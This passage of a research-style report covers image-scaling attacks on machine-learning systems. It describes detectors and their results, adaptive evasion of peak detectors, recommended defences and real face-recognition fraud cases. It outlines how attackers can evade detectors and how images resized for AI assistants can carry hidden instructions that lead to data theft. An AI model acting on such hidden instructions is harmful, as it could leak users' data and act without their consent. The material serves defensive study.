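The researchers set the thresholds on one image collection, without examples of attacks, and tested the checks on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from another. By majority vote, the three checks missed 0.2% of attack images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones. Each check took 3 to 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. Most of the missed attack images had failed to produce the target's label on commercial services, so missing them would have done little harm.

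The checks did less well in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, perhaps because its attack images all met the concealment condition. The study also found that clean photographs can have several bright points in their spectrum, for example from the regular pattern of a car's radiator grille.

The study also proposed new detectors. Two look for peaks where the resizer's sampling grid should produce them, instead of counting peaks anywhere in the spectrum. Others apply the selective median filter and measure how much the whole picture, or small patches of it, change.

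The table gives the main results, with each detector's threshold set to flag about 1% of clean images. Half the test images were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. The last column gives the share of hidden triggers each detector found, calculated from its accuracy and false alarms.

| Detector | Accuracy, whole picture replaced | Accuracy, small trigger | Triggers found |
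|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of expected peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Position of peaks | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Median filter, small patches of the full-size image | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |
| Median filter, whole image | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Brightness histogram | 98.9% | 50.4% | 2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging, squared difference | 98.5% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Darkest nearby value, structural similarity | 85.2% | 49.8% | 1% |
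| Number of bright points | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

The study reports that its patch methods detect at least three in four local attacks, but that figure is their accuracy, and the methods found only a little over half of the triggers. The perfect score for replaced pictures also needs some caution, because the test included about 293 clean images. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

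The best detector's accuracy also varied with the trigger's colour, from 90% for a black square to 79% for a rainbow-coloured one. Setting the threshold with a different trigger from the one being detected made almost no difference, so a defender does not need to know the trigger in advance.

An adaptive attacker easily evaded the two peak detectors, which did best against ordinary attacks. Two thirds of the images in these tests were attacks, so the detection rates below are again calculated from the reported accuracy.

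| Evasion | Attack images detected | Attack success rate | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture: weaken the expected peaks to a fifth | about 45% | 84% | 18.0 dB |
| Whole picture: add weak false peaks | about 43% | 99% | 19.4 dB |
| Small trigger: remove the expected peaks | about 0% | 78% | 32.8 dB |
| Small trigger: add weak false peaks | about 0% | 83% | 22.8 dB |

An attacker who replaces the whole picture can evade a peak detector only with a visible loss of brightness and contrast, but one who hides a small trigger can remove the peaks and still closely match the source. If a peak detector finds no peaks in a training set, that is therefore only weak evidence that the set contains no hidden triggers.

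*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* recommends combining peak detectors with detectors that compare pixels, which it considers robust. It bases this judgement on how enlargement works and on earlier tests of the median filter, and reports no tests of a new adaptive attack on these detectors. It also acknowledges an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches.

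Adversarial examples can also evade detection. Gao and colleagues found that their images passed all three *Decamouflage* checks because the changes were too small to distinguish from the normal effects of resizing. They suggest that a detector trained on such images might still find them.

Recompressing uploads is not a dependable substitute for detection. In the 2023 study, saving the attack images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the success rate for replaced pictures to 24%, but 74% of the hidden triggers still worked. Newer detectors from Xia and Chen and from Shen and colleagues check for transparency and gain-map attacks, so they do not replace a detector for resizing attacks.

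### Measures outside the resizer

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of resizer, because attacks are not limited to the three common methods. This seems to conflict with the good results for area averaging, but Trail of Bits has not published an attack on that method. The advice makes more sense for AI assistants, which may also follow instructions visible at full size or sent as ordinary text.

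The firm recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images, showing users what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. It does not estimate the costs. The costs in the table, and the two measures on training data and a shared resizer, follow from how the attacks and defences work.

| Measure | Main cost | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Limit upload size and avoid shrinking | Rejected photographs, or higher processing costs if the limit is generous | Wrong decisions and hidden instructions |
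| Show the processed image to users and reviewers | Changes to the interface and more time per image | Hidden instructions, and false enrolment in face recognition |
| Store resized training images | Storage and time for inspection | Data poisoning and lost engineering time |
| Use one tested resizer throughout | Software changes, testing and possibly retraining | All three main harms, and accidental faults |
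| Require confirmation of sensitive actions | Interruptions and less automation | Data theft and other actions by AI assistants |

A size limit works best when the service no longer has to resize images. If a model takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and the service accepts up to 448 × 448, nearest-neighbour resizing still discards three quarters of the pixels in the largest images. Many people would have to shrink their photographs before uploading them, but they could then see the smaller version.

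A preview helps only if it shows the exact pixels that the model will receive, not a copy shrunk by the browser. A reviewer should see the full-size picture next to the processed version, which on its own may look like an ordinary photograph of someone else. Trail of Bits wants previews in command-line tools and programming interfaces too, but they cannot protect a fully automatic process, where nobody looks at them.

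Resized training images need fairly little storage. An uncompressed colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up about 150 kilobytes, so a million of them need about 150 gigabytes. The team should train on these stored files, because resizing the originals again could produce different pixels. If it wants random crops, it can take them from slightly larger stored images. Cropping the stored images loses the protection of random cropping before resizing, so the stored copies should come from a safe resizer.

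Changing the resizer causes the most problems in a system that is already in use. Gao and colleagues list new software dependencies, lower performance and possible retraining as reasons operators might prefer an add-on filter. They still recommend a resizer that is robust by design, because the median filter left a weakness. Developers of a new system can avoid most of these problems by choosing the resizer before they train the model. Using the same resizer for content checks, training and live use also prevents a content check from approving a different picture from the one the model receives.

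When the assistant asks for confirmation, it should state exactly what it will do, such as which calendar entries it will send and to what address. Users may approve a general request out of habit. Confirmation does not help when a content filter has mislabelled an image or a model has been trained on poisoned data.

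## What incident records and threat catalogues show

Researchers carried out nearly all the preprocessing attacks described so far. A general web search for such attacks outside research found only studies and demonstrations. It did not cover the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI failures), the CVE and NVD lists of software vulnerabilities, vendors' security advisories or news from 2026, so any of these may contain a real case.

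In 2019, Xiao and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence of anyone using image-scaling attacks to poison training data. They still considered the risk real, because developers rarely worry about poisoning in large public collections such as ImageNet. Developers expect somebody to notice large numbers of wrong labels, but nobody would if the files looked right at full size.

News headlines are an unreliable guide to real use of these attacks. TechRadar ran *AI chatbot users beware* under a headline saying that hackers "are now hiding malware" in images, but the article describes a Trail of Bits demonstration in which researchers hid text instructions and no criminals took part.

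Even a complete search that found no public record would not rule out past attacks. Suppose attackers have used the method *k* times, and each attack has an independent probability *q* of being recognised and published. The chance of finding no public record is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. If no record is found, the 95% upper confidence limit on *k* is about 30 if *q* is 10%, and about 3,000 if *q* is 0.1%.

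### Documented fraud against face recognition

Criminals have defeated face recognition by means other than attacks on preprocessing. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes two people who gained access to a Shanghai government tax system. From 2018 they used a shell company to send invoices through the system to supposed clients.

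MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also lists the case in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, the offenders used a virtual camera app, which passes a video to other software as if a camera were recording it. They used the app to feed a generated video of the victim to the face recognition service, which accepted it.

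NIST (2025) describes two American cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Both involved ID.me, a company that checked identities for state agencies paying unemployment benefits.

| Case | Date | Method | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax system | From 2018 | Generated video through a virtual camera | $77 million |
| Claims for US unemployment benefits | Second half of 2020 | Masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people | More than 80,000 attempts |
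| New Jersey man, according to federal prosecutors | 2022 | Fake driving licences and various wigs | $2.5 million scheme |

AVID says the Shanghai offenders collected $77 million, while MITRE (2023) reports losses of more than $77 million. Both accounts describe the same case and may share a source, so they don't independently confirm the amount. The face value of false invoices can also be much higher than the offenders' profit. The $2.5 million in the New Jersey case covers the whole scheme, and NIST does not say how much of it depended on deceiving face recognition.

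The figure of 80,000 attempts is ID.me's own count. It does not show how many attempts succeeded, and one person can make many. ID.me sells protection against such fraud, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears.

Other vendors' claims are weaker still. SecurityBrief US quotes the chief scientist of iProov, which sells face verification, on an "explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months, but he gave no figure. Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* cites a survey by Jumio, another identity vendor, in which 52% of respondents believed they could spot a deepfake video, which measures confidence rather than fraud. The article also mentions a Chinese victim who lost more than $600,000 to someone impersonating a friend on video, but that fraud deceived a person, not a recognition system.

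Case studies in threat catalogues may also describe tests rather than crimes. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on an ATLAS entry about remote identity checks. In a test environment, iProov's own testers used widely available face-swap tools and virtual camera software to pass liveness checks and complete verification under a false identity.

### Why offenders chose these methods

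The accounts do not give the offenders' reasons for choosing their methods, but the methods suggest some. The Shanghai offenders needed to show the software the victim's face, and nothing in the record suggests that a person was also checking the video, so they apparently had nothing to gain by disguising the face. A virtual camera also supplies a moving face, which may pass a liveness check, and the attacker does not need to know how the system resizes images.

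Wigs and masks require even less technical knowledge. A remote applicant who fails can often try again, perhaps under another name, so even a crude method that rarely succeeds can be worthwhile. The criminals in these cases were targeting remote identity checks and had no reason to hide the attack from a human viewer, so the cases provide little evidence about attacks in which a person inspects the full-size image. They also don't show what a dishonest employee might do with an enrolment photograph or a training set.

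### How catalogues classify preprocessing attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by whether they occur during training or use. Its diagram of attacks on predictive AI, the kind that assigns labels or makes forecasts, has no separate class for preprocessing. An image-scaling attack on a model in use fits best under evasion, in which an attacker alters the model's input, and an attack on training images fits under poisoning.

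Image-scaling attacks fit the evasion category only loosely, because NIST's account of evasion centres on adversarial examples, while a scaling attack does not depend on a model error. A developer who looks up remedies for evasion will find three approaches that NIST considers most promising: training on adversarial examples with correct labels, testing predictions under added noise, and formally verifying the model's output. All three concern the model, and none can restore image content that the resizer has already discarded.

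Denial of engineering effort is also hard to classify in the taxonomy. The nearest goal is "availability breakdown", in which an attacker disrupts timely and reliable access to a service. Developers who spend weeks debugging an unreleased model lose time even though no service has failed.

The NIST taxonomy's 449 references do not include the 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues or the 2020 studies by Quiring and colleagues. NIST says that its survey is not exhaustive and that the field has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021. The omission suggests that image-scaling attacks are not central to the field, but it is not evidence that they are harmless.

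MITRE ATLAS grades the maturity of each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The closest match found in a partial search of the catalogue is *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, a technique for hiding instructions to a language model. According to MITRE D3FEND, this includes instructions hidden in an image's pixels or in a file's metadata. A third-party copy of the entry, from insidejob, lists the grade as "Demonstrated", meaning shown in research or under controlled conditions. Because the entry also covers encoded text and text in the colour of its background, the grade does not establish how mature resizing attacks are on their own.

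Broad categories can also mislead anyone who counts incidents. AVID files the Shanghai fraud under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE's fact sheet calls it an "adversarial attack". But according to the ATLAS record, the offenders replaced the camera's signal with a generated video, so the fraud was an injection attack. A researcher who relied on the labels might count the case as evidence that criminals subtly alter pixels.

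### Huawei's advice to developers

Huawei Cloud's *Model Attack Based on Sample Preprocessing* treats resizing attacks as a separate topic. It notes that an attacker may need to change only part of a picture, such as the key words on a certificate. Leaving the rest unchanged leaves fewer traces for a reviewer to notice.

Huawei Cloud describes the attack as easy to defend against and recommends OpenCV's Lanczos method, which it says "can directly prevent such attacks". The evidence does not support this, because Quiring and colleagues got similar results for Lanczos and for bicubic resizing, which is vulnerable. At a scaling ratio of exactly 7, OpenCV's Lanczos method should behave like nearest-neighbour resizing.

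The page also lists OpenCV's area method, which resisted attacks much better in tests, but does not recommend it. The page's other suggestion, cropping each image at random before resizing, is sounder. A developer who followed only the advice on Lanczos could think the problem was solved and stop checking for it.

### Do simpler attacks suffice?

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers have easier options. The best evidence comes from a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which NIST summarises. They examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. About 100 were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images rather than calculating optimal changes to the pixels.

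The phishing sample is more informative than the face recognition cases because phishing attackers have a reason to disguise images. They need a page that looks genuine to the victim but that the detector fails to recognise. Even so, the attackers in the sample used methods available in any image editor.

However, the sample contains only cases in which the detector was unsure. A successful image-scaling attack would give the detector a clear picture of something harmless, so the detector would probably pass it with confidence and no analyst would see it. The study shows that simple methods are common among the attacks that reach analysts, but it may miss the best-concealed ones.

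Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examined four device models and found ordinary security flaws, including unencrypted traffic and stored face pictures that an intruder could reach. An intruder with access to a device's files or traffic has little need to predict how it resizes images.

Technical difficulty is becoming a weaker explanation. Trail of Bits has built Anamorpher, a program that makes attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, so attackers no longer have to work out the mathematics. They still need a suitable target and a reason to hide the picture.

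### Or do concealed attacks go unrecognised?

The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody identifies them. MITRE's *added camera hijack case study*, part of an early list of attacks on machine learning, describes production systems as having little or no logging or alerting. If an operator keeps only the model's answer, an investigator cannot later find out what the resizer produced.

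Few respondents in the developer survey suspected tampering, so developers may also record damage from an attack as an ordinary fault. A developer who finds a cat image in a folder of dog images may delete the file, retrain the model and close the report as "bad data", and the case would then not reach any incident database.

Both explanations can be true, for different harms. The availability of simpler attacks explains the fraud at remote identity checks well, because disguise has little use there. It explains the lack of cases in training data less well, because disguise is useful there and few teams inspect the resized files. Fraud also produces victims and missing money, which give somebody a reason to investigate, while a slightly worse model often produces neither.

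### Logs that could settle the question

Many operators could keep the records needed to test both explanations. The signs in the table are inferred from how the attacks work, and each can also have an innocent cause.

| Record | Sign of a concealed attack | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original upload and the exact pixels sent to the model | They show different subjects | A faulty decoder or resizer, which would affect many other files |
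| Each customer's requests | Many grids, checkerboards or near-identical images before an unusual upload | A developer testing the service |
| Enrolment file, aligned face crop and later matches | The system rejects the employee but admits someone else under the same name | A poor photograph, or two people who look alike |
| Closed bug reports with the faulty files attached | Several wrong pictures from one contributor, all much larger than the model's input | An error in the contributor's software |

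Request logs can help reveal attacks because an attacker may have to probe a service's settings before sending a successful file. An attacker who already knows the resizer can skip the probing, so a log with no sign of it does not rule out an attack.

An audit of stored files can be quick. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%, run on 100,000 uploads, would flag about 1,000 clean files. A reviewer who spends ten seconds comparing each original with its resized version would finish in under three hours. If the audit can catch every attack and finds none, the true share of attacks is probably below 3 in 100,000. If the detector catches only half of them, that limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. If attackers adapt to evade the detector, the limit could be much higher.

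If audits at many services found nothing, the case that attackers use simpler methods would be much stronger. Even a few disguised files among unquestioned uploads would support the view that such attacks go unrecognised. Investigators could also re-examine files from known frauds, because nobody may have checked the resizer's output, even where the records describe how the offender got in.

Keeping original images creates a security risk, particularly for face recognition, because a store of enrolment photographs is a target for thieves. Trend Micro found reachable face files, so operators cannot assume such a store is safe. An operator could encrypt the originals, allow only investigators to access them and delete them after a fixed period, but deleting them too soon would remove evidence of attacks that take months to cause visible harm.
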